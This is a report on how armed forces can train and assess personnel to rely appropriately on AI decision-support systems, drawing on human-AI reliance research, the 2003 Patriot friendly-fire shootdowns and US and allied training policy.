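# Training Military Personnel to Rely Appropriately on AI Decision Support

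## What calibrated reliance is and how it is measured

Armed forces increasingly give their personnel decision-support systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). These systems provide information or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. For the staff officers who gather information and prepare plans for a commander, such a system may mark vehicles in drone imagery, rank possible targets, summarise intelligence reports, estimate how much fuel an advance will need or draft alternative plans. The officer decides what to do with the result and is responsible for that decision.

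All AI decision-support systems make mistakes, and a wrong answer often looks much like a right one, so a good deal depends on how people treat the advice. Calibrated reliance, which some researchers call "appropriate reliance", means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Official policy calls for armed forces to train users to do this, and military schools have begun to teach courses on it. It is hard to tell whether a course works, because training can change what people say about AI without changing how they use it. Training can also make their use of it worse.

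### Trust, reliance and error

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on its recommendations. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argued that trust guides people's use of a machine when the machine is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for them to understand it fully. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a paper on military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines trust as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks. An officer may distrust a system but still use it because time is short and there is no other source, or may speak well of a system but ignore its recommendations.

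Konaev and her co-authors use "calibration" for the match between a user's trust and a technology's capability. This is a weaker standard than calibrated reliance, because an officer can know that a system is right four times in five without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong.

People can rely on a system too much or too little. Over-reliance, which many sources call automation bias, is following wrong advice, or failing to check because the system raised no alarm. Under-reliance, often called algorithm aversion, is rejecting correct advice. Lee and See call roughly the same two errors misuse and disuse, and they warn that treating reliance as yes-or-no is a simplification, since people often rely on a machine by degrees. For military work, Konaev and colleagues list lost time and efficiency as harms of under-reliance, and dependence on limited or untested technology as a harm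 of over-reliance.

Over-reliance takes two forms. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong recommendation, as when image-analysis software labels a fuel truck as a missile launcher and an analyst passes the label on. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when the software marks nothing in a frame that contains a real launcher and the analyst moves to the next frame. Omission errors often result from complacency, which is checking a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Complacency can go on for months without harm if the system happens to be right, so a count of accidents will miss it. A test that consists only of recommendations will miss omission errors, so it must also include events that the system overlooks.

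### Four outcomes and a worked example

When a system does give advice, and the correct answer is known, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (commission error) | Correct decision: the person catches the error |

The follow rate is the share of recommendations that a person accepts. A single follow rate for all advice provides very little information about whether the person relies on the AI appropriately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. The person is right in every case if they reject only wrong advice, but in only 33.3% of cases if they reject only right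 advice. Measuring calibrated reliance therefore requires separate follow rates for right and wrong advice.

In an example with invented figures, an AI gives an officer 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Rejecting a recommendation means choosing the other answer, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. The example compares the officer before any training with the same officer after course A or course B.

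| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Difference between follow rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 76 + 4 = 80 | 15 points |
| After course A | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 60 + 8 = 68 | 15 points |
| After course B | 74 (92.5%) | 6 (30%) | 74 + 14 = 88 | 62.5 points |

Before training, the officer makes 80 correct decisions, the same number that accepting every recommendation would give, because the officer catches four errors but also rejects four good recommendations.

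Course A reduces over-reliance, since the officer now follows 12 wrong recommendations instead of 16. An evaluator who tested the officer only with wrong advice would report a success, yet the officer makes 12 more mistakes overall than before. The course taught general suspicion, which lowered the follow rate by 20 points for both right and wrong advice, and right advice was four times as common. When a system is right 80% of the time, a course that lowers the follow rate on right advice by one point must lower it on wrong advice by more than four points to reduce total mistakes. Course B lowered it by 2.5 points on right advice and 50 points on wrong advice, so total mistakes fell.

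The last column is a simple measure of discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Course A left it at 15 points, and course B raised it to 62.5. It also gives a rough idea of how well officers would decide if the system got worse, for example because the enemy changed its camouflage. If the advice were right only half the time and each officer's two follow rates stayed the same, the untrained officer and the graduate of course A would both be right in 57.5% of cases, and the graduate of course B in about 81%.

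Counting correct decisions gives every mistake equal weight, but in war mistakes are seldom equally harmful. Course A removed four commission errors and added 16 rejections of good advice. A commander who thinks following a wrong recommendation does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one could reasonably prefer Course A to no training. Course B would still be better than Course A on both kinds of error.

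Real experiments produce the same patterns, although the ones that follow changed how the AI was presented and did not train anyone. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI that played devil's advocate instead of simply recommending an answer. Over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, whether the AI performed well or badly, roughly as in course A.

The opposite case, in which people accept more advice without getting much better at judging it, is easier to mistake for success. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data, with an explanation for each. The group with the fuller display made more correct decisions (66.9% against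 61.8%), but mostly because it accepted more advice. It followed right advice 77.4% of the time, against 67.8% for the other group, and wrong advice 64.6% of the time, against 56.2%. The gap between the two rates was 12.8 points with the fuller display and 11.6 without it, so people were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. The increase in following wrong advice is less certain, because behaviour on wrong advice did not differ detectably across the experiment's four groups. Accepting every verdict would have given a score of 75%, higher than either group's. A military course that persuaded officers to accept more advice from a good system would likewise raise their scores without making them better at noticing when the system fails.

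Psychologists have a more formal way to separate general willingness from discrimination. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, borrow it from signal detection theory, which began with the problem of telling a signal from noise. Write H for the follow rate on right advice, F for the follow rate on wrong advice, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

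discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means a general tendency to accept advice. For the invented officer, c is about −1.24 before training and about −0.46 after either course, so both courses made the officer more sceptical by the same amount. But d′, which starts at 0.80, drops to 0.42 after course A and rises to 1.96 after course B. On this scale, course A also somewhat reduced discrimination, because a gap between 95% and 80% gives a larger d′ than an equal gap nearer 50%. The simple difference between follow rates is easier to explain to a class, but d′ is safer when the rates are close to 0 or 100%.

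### Why researchers look at disputed cases

A person's answer can match an AI's advice without being influenced by it. An officer who had already identified a vehicle as a launcher, for example, would have given that answer without the advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. The study therefore measures reliance only where the first answer and the advice differ.

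Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed two separate measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. A perfectly calibrated user would score 100% on both.

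Suppose that before training, the invented officer's first answer matched 66 of the 80 right recommendations and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. That leaves 14 disputes in which the AI was right and 14 in which it was wrong. To reach the totals in the table, the officer must have given way in 10 of each. Relative AI reliance is then 10 out of 14, or 71%, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 14, or 29%. Because the officer gave way as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, the 15-point difference came entirely from what the officer already knew about vehicles, not from any judgement about the advice.

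Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by dermatologists, colonoscopists, people judging online reviews and others. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI's opposing advice was right, people adopted it only 34% of the time; when it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, sticking to their own answers caused more errors than it prevented. None of these people were soldiers or making decisions under fire, but the result is a reason not to assume that over-reliance is always the problem training has to correct.

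The drawback of recording a first answer is that it makes people think before they see the advice, which many real systems don't do. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out that in a common working arrangement, the recommendation comes first and nobody records an independent decision. For example, an analyst's screen may already show a red box around a truck when the analyst first looks at it. Leaving out the first answer often makes a test closer to the job, but it also makes the influence of the advice harder to isolate. Evaluators can get some of both benefits by having a separate group do the same cases without AI.

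A more basic limit is that every measure so far needs someone who knows the right answer. That works for identifying an aircraft, the task researchers set for West Point cadets, or for checking whether a report cites a real document. Where the answer is a probability, forecasters score it against what later happened. These measures work much less well for a commander's choice between two plans. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, give the example of a hiker who follows a tool's correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter on it in a storm, slips and is injured. The advice was right, but the hiker had asked the wrong question. They conclude that calibration suits well-defined problems and is misapplied to open-ended ones, where goals and options are unsettled. Much staff work is open-ended. A trainer can still put a checkable mistake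 into a draft plan, such as a bridge that does not exist, and see who finds it. That tests whether officers verify details, but not whether they would have noticed that the whole plan pursued the wrong objective.

### What an evaluation of a course can measure

A school can collect four kinds of evidence on whether its course worked. Satisfaction is whether students liked the course and thought it useful, recorded on a form on the last day. Knowledge is what they can explain in a written test, such as why a language model sometimes invents a source. Knowledge of how AI systems work, what they do well and how they fail is usually called AI literacy. Stated attitude is what students say about their trust in AI, normally on a rating scale. Behaviour is what they do with advice whose quality the examiners know and the students do not.

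Behaviour is the most expensive of the four to measure, but it is the only one that shows calibrated reliance directly. Students can enjoy a course and pass its test but still accept the next invented source they see.

Asking people about their attitude to an AI is a weak substitute for observing what they do with its advice, although a questionnaire takes only five minutes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendation, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behavior. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues showed people forecasts of rain, or of whether a borrower would repay a loan, and adjusted the displayed probabilities in several ways. One adjustment, which allowed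 for the way people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, made decisions track the forecasts significantly more closely but did not appear to change ratings of trust.

Even an accurate trust rating would not show whether training improved reliance. The invented officer follows 92 recommendations in 100 before training, 72 after course A and 80 after course B. Graduates of both courses could truthfully report that they now trust the AI less, but only one course helped. Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that evaluators look at objective performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

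### A design that would show an effect

To show that training changed behaviour, a study needs to randomly assign some people to the course and others to no course or to an unrelated one of the same length. Testing a single class before and after the course is not enough, because students may improve simply from taking the test a second time. Nor is comparing volunteers with non-volunteers, because people who sign up for a course on AI probably differ from those who don't.

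Both groups then work through the same fresh cases, with a mix of right and wrong advice, and the evaluators report separately how often each group follows the right advice and how often it follows the wrong advice. If the system can also miss things, some cases should contain an event that it fails to flag. The proportion of wrong advice is hard to choose. A good system may err once in fifty cases, and a test with that error rate would need hundreds of cases to measure over-reliance. Raising the rate to one in two makes the test shorter, but participants then learn during the test to expect errors.

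The number of participants and cases also limits how small an effect a study can detect. Mishra and her co-authors gave each participant 16 cases, four of them with wrong advice. With 60 people in each of four groups, they calculated that the smallest difference in correct decisions they could reliably detect between two groups was about six percentage points. A study of a fifteen-officer staff-college seminar could detect only a very large effect, so a null result from it would be weak evidence of no effect.

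In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly lay people or paid online workers, and most of the research measured single encounters with a system. Officers have expertise, rank and a commander to answer to, and any of these could make them rely on a system more or less than novices do.

The study should also test everyone again after a delay, preferably with no reminder of the course, because almost anyone will look for AI errors on the day of a lesson about them. The delayed test measures retention, which is how much of the training effect remains after weeks or months. The delay should be similar to the gap between the classroom and the job, which may be a year for an officer posted elsewhere after staff college. If the delayed test includes a system that the course never used, it will also measure transfer, which is how much of the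 training effect carries over to an untrained task or system. The control group must take the delayed test too, because its members will have been using AI in the meantime.

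## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the retraining of missile crews

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system's computer had misclassified the aircraft, and soldiers acted on the error. The Army then reviewed the crews' training and changed some of it, but there is very little public data on whether the changes worked.

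Patriot consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station in a van. Its software applies criteria that engineers programmed, so it is not AI in the current sense of software that learns from data. The software sorts objects on the radar into aircraft, ballistic missiles and other types and, according to MIT Technology Review, displays its conclusions as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode a soldier must authorise each launch, so Patriot works as a decision-support system. In automatic mode it fires unless a soldier stops it, so a crew that hesitates allows the launch.

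### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, local time (the summary dates the accident 22 March), the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at one in self-defence.

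The crew had one quick check, a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The crew sent the signal and got no reply. The board thought a power failure had most likely disabled the Tornado's IFF without triggering a cockpit warning. It also thought the accident was more likely because the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using.

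This check was only partly independent of the computer's conclusion, because the computer already used the absence of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. The crew could get fully independent evidence only from outside the van, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

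According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, put it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a paper named partly for the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it. Neither he nor the board said what moment they were counting from. The difference matters for training because a crew might query headquarters or watch the track longer if it has a minute, but can do almost nothing in less than ten seconds. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

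The crew relied too much on the system, but the Army had trained them to do so and had discouraged waiting. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms or the specific threats in Iraq. But the board listed training and firing doctrine together as only one of eight contributory factors. Another was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was very broad because it covered weapons from all over the world. The American investigators found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) quotes a news release saying that the crew fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement".

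### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready. This precaution failed less than two weeks later, as Hawley (2017) described in *Patriot Wars*.

Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. Operators at two batteries and a command centre believed that an Iraqi missile was coming, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Their agreement was weak confirmation if all three sites were relying on Patriot's own radar data.

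The tactical director, the officer who controlled the batteries' fire from the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to get the launchers ready. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The tactical director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure. The interceptor had its own seeker for the last part of its flight, and with no ballistic missile there, it homed in on the F/A-18. CBS News identified the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a bombing run near Karbala.

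Two separate misunderstandings led to this launch. Soldiers accepted a false track, which a better-trained crew might or might not have recognised. The tactical director also misjudged what an order would do, a mistake that deeper knowledge of the system could more plausibly have prevented. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

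### What Patriot training left out

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that operators had learned to trust the software and that their procedures were largely automatic. This suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units there might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate could be fatal.

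Trusting the system worked well for the crews against real missiles. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Including the two shootdowns, US units made 11 engagements, of which 18% were mistakes. This percentage is not a follow rate because it leaves out any false alarms that crews noticed and rejected.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. He was worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They found that tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles, but nobody had put this into operator training or procedures. The Army's inquiry criticised crew training for its "rote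 drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), tactical control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had weakened.

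Hawley's team worked backwards from two accidents and had no comparison group. Dozens of other Patriot units, presumably with much the same training, finished the war without shooting down a friendly aircraft, perhaps because they never encountered a convincing false alarm. However, Hawley's explanation predated the accidents. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army about how it was using Patriot's automation, and he recalled that one of the investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq.

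### Recommendations and changes

Hawley's team made two main recommendations in October 2004. One was to redesign the system's automation and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the software, actually decided whether to fire. The other was to develop crews with far more expertise.

To Hawley, expertise meant knowing how the software reached its classifications, so that operators could recognise a situation it would handle badly. Besides classroom time, they would need to work through difficult cases with expert instructors and stay in the job. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley wrote that reaching even a journeyman's level takes several years of full-time work. The Defense Science Board also wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The aim was to teach crews when to rely on the software, not to make them suspicious of it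 in general. Psychologists have tested a similar kind of practice on trainees in simulated cockpits and control rooms.

The fastest change was a restriction on firing rather than a change in training. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The rule worked much like general suspicion of the system, since it restricted right and wrong launches alike. Crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask permission. No more missiles came, so the rule never caused harm in this way, and Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

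The Army also added a control called Weapon Safe, which required operators to consent explicitly to each engagement and replaced the risky practice of putting launchers on standby. It tried out a larger fire coordination centre at the battalion command post too, because a two-person crew in a van no longer seemed enough.

Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the curriculum and taught trainees to query the system to check its classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system was not always right. But the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, most of the new material was simply added to old courses, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

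Hawley's team and the Air Defense School also built a demonstration course to show what training for expertise would look like. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit took it, and Hawley reported that it worked well and was well received, but he gave no figures. Units could later acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

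### Did the retraining work?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the retraining affected crews' decisions. The full inquiry reports on the shootdowns are secret, so an unpublished measurement may exist.

The nearest substitute is a series of operational tests of new Patriot software. In the test of a major upgrade in about 2006, which Hawley's laboratory helped to evaluate, friendly shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". This is poor evidence against better training, because the soldiers had not received it. Their training had met its schedule but missed its performance goals, and Hawley saw a return of the problems he had criticised in earlier training. The test also introduced new software and a new command arrangement together, so it could not isolate the effect of either.

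In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who had concluded from the most recent Patriot test that the system now demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still happened in tests, particularly when operators faced situations they had never seen or trained for. If so, crews may have learned to recognise the accidents of 2003 without getting much better at judging unfamiliar tracks. But nobody can tell how much they improved without counts of correct and incorrect engagements.

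### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy has a similar system, Aegis, which defends warships against aircraft and missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify targets, recommend engagements or fire without a human command. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors would help identify a single radar track, and they could do this manually even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode.

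Kahn and her co-authors also quote a 1991 Navy training manual, which warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and advised crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. The Patriot crews had received no comparable warning. But the same passage told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it did not reply correctly. A Navy crew following this advice in the position of the battery that shot down the Tornado might well have fired too.

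The Navy's approach had already failed once, in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, its crew had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one and the ship fired.

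The Vincennes crew acted against correct information, which resembles under-reliance in its effect. It is less clear whether they distrusted Aegis. Under extreme stress, they may have misread or misheard the data, and a lesson about trust would not have fixed that. The 1991 manual was written three years after the accident, so it cannot show what the crew had learned about the system.

Besides training, Patriot and Aegis differed in their default mode, the number of people involved and the mission, and any of these could explain why Patriot crews deferred more to the machine. The accidents also don't show that the Navy's approach is safer. The Vincennes shootdown killed about a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot shootdowns, and more recently a Navy cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s, as TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*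 reported. Ranking the two approaches would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how often its crews nearly fired on them.

A rival explanation puts more weight on how the military buys and builds its software. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as two of four cases for this view. A third is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with a tanker. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the navigation software. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this explanation well, because Patriot allowed an order to get ready to become an order to fire. Weapon Safe removed that risk for every crew, including badly trained ones, whereas training would have had to teach each new soldier to avoid it. Hawley's history of Patriot also supports this view, since evaluators often dismissed operators'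 difficulties as training problems to fix later, and most were never fixed.

Crews still needed training after the design improved, however. Hawley's team was mildly surprised that each change to the controls altered how crews used the system and gave them new things to learn. Hawley also came to doubt how much training could achieve. Vane had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thought that people are very poor at staying alert through such a shift and then taking over correctly. After more than 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

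## What law, policy and doctrine require of training

Since the Patriot shootdowns, governments have adopted several texts under which armed forces should train the people who use AI. The US State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is more detailed and incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Individual commands also have their own plans. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes one from Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and maintains the Air Force's equipment.

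| Text | Who needs training | In what | To what standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | People who use military AI or approve its use | What the systems can and cannot do | Enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and reduce automation bias | No outside body |
| Department of Defense directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The system's abilities and limits, doctrine and procedures | Enough to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The armed service; for some autonomous weapons, three senior officials as well |
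| Pentagon ethical principles (2020) | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, how it was developed and how to operate it | "Appropriate understanding" | The principles name nobody |
| Air Force Materiel Command strategy | Staff in all roles | Data and AI literacy | Certification programmes, still at the planning stage | The command itself |

In three of the four, the standard depends on the word "appropriate", and the armed force concerned largely decides what that means.

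### The declaration, the UN draft and allied policy

The declaration's training provision uses the term "automation bias", which does not appear in the US directive. The provision also applies to all decision-support systems, because the declaration defines AI to include software that only generates recommendations. It covers people who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it.

But the provision mentions only over-reliance on advice, not under-reliance. A course like the hypothetical course A would reduce automation bias, and a government could cite it as compliance.

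Nobody outside each government checks whether it follows the declaration. MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* reported that the State Department called the original version "non-legally binding", and the full text lists what states "should" do. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the declaration, a phrase broad enough to cover either a test result or a press release.

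At the United Nations, a group of government experts has been drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote its provisional text of May 2025, under which states would "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The clause doesn't specify which measures, so a state might satisfy it by redesigning a screen instead of training operators. The draft is not binding, and because it covers autonomous weapons, it may not apply to a planning tool in a headquarters.

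Allied policies use similar language. In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence adopted a principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. In November 2024 it issued JSP 936, a directive on putting its AI principles into practice. NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, commits members to AI that is appropriately understandable and allows appropriate human-machine interaction.

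### Directive 3000.09 and its limits

The US directive is firmer and requires each armed service to certify that operators have had training in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The service must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to deceive it.

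Some autonomous weapons need a further review before the military can field them. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the training, controls and doctrine have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

Weapons that a crew supervises while defending a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review. Patriot guarding an airfield and Aegis guarding a cruiser appear to fit this exemption. The service that designs the training for such systems therefore also certifies it, even though the Army's own training standard was the problem when Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003.

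The directive covers only some decision support. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected targets by priority. Software in an armed drone's control station that highlights a truck for the pilot therefore falls under the directive. A headquarters program that ranks the same truck among 500 other possible targets probably does not, although its ranking may matter more because it determines which trucks anyone looks at. The boundary is arguable because the directive takes its definition of a weapon system from a separate dictionary.

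The Maven Smart System, which fuses data from many sensors and helps American staffs identify targets, is an important borderline case. If it counts as a stand-alone tool, the duty to certify training does not cover its users, and the general principles and the voluntary declaration apply instead.

The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in September 2026, but senior officials want to change it. *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, in The Cipher Brief, reported that Under Secretary Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May that it "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. Senator Joni Ernst, who raised the question, worried that the Pentagon was connecting AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen. A new version could extend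 the training duty to targeting software or loosen the duty for everyone.

### Strategy and statute in the United States

The main American guidance on responsible use of AI outside weapons is a 2021 Pentagon memo with six basic tenets, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has noted that it is only a memo, which has less force than a directive.

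In October 2026, the GAO published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said the requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is too small to represent all the projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The office that helps manage education on the tenets was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

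A January 2026 memo committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, so many more people will receive AI advice.

Air Force Materiel Command's plan is an example of how one command can turn such policy into training. It has four phases, and the command must meet the criteria for one before starting the next. Training comes third, after the command inventories its data and AI uses and creates a governance board. The command now writes "super intelligence" for AI, as an executive order of September 2026 requires. It plans to offer literacy training and certificates, but it could provide both without observing how anyone handles a wrong recommendation.

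Congress also required the Pentagon, in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, to write a strategy for educating service members about AI. The act for fiscal year 2026 added AI to the annual cybersecurity training that personnel take, but that training is about protecting systems rather than judging their advice.

The bill for fiscal year 2027 could go further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that sets out what human judgment over AI and autonomous weapons would involve. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near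 misses.

Most of these are properties of the machine, and a system could have all of them while its operator accepts whatever it recommends. The records would still be useful for training. If they also showed what the operator decided and what the target turned out to be, the military could calculate how often operators followed right and wrong advice in real operations.

None of this was law by mid-November. The House had passed its own bill, but the Senate had not taken up the committee's bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress fails to enact a final version before 3 January 2027. Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee after that. He co-sponsored the bill that the committee took most of the language from.

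### Turning "human judgment" into a test

Directive 3000.09 never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying over ambiguities from the 2012 version, including this phrase. American policy does not require a "human in the loop", though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the revision that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy, and the 2023 directive does not use it either.

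Some vagueness is reasonable because a crew with a minute to stop a missile cannot exercise judgment in the same way as a staff with a day to plan a raid, and no single rule would suit both. But the services could still derive a specific test for each system from a general principle, and the directive does not require them to.

The directive comes closest to setting such a test with the words "certify" and "demonstrated". One service could certify its operators after a lecture and a written quiz. Another could give each operator 40 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and require the operator to accept at least 27 of the 30 good ones and reject at least seven of the bad ones. Both could claim to have met the directive, but only the second would have observed its operators' judgment. An operator who could not tell good advice from bad would pass the second service's test less than once in a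 thousand attempts, whatever share of the advice they accepted.

To pass, operators should have to accept sound recommendations as well as reject faulty ones. The directive treats these two requirements more evenly than the declaration does. The directive's glossary explains that reducing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so an operator who refuses every recommendation would not meet its intent.

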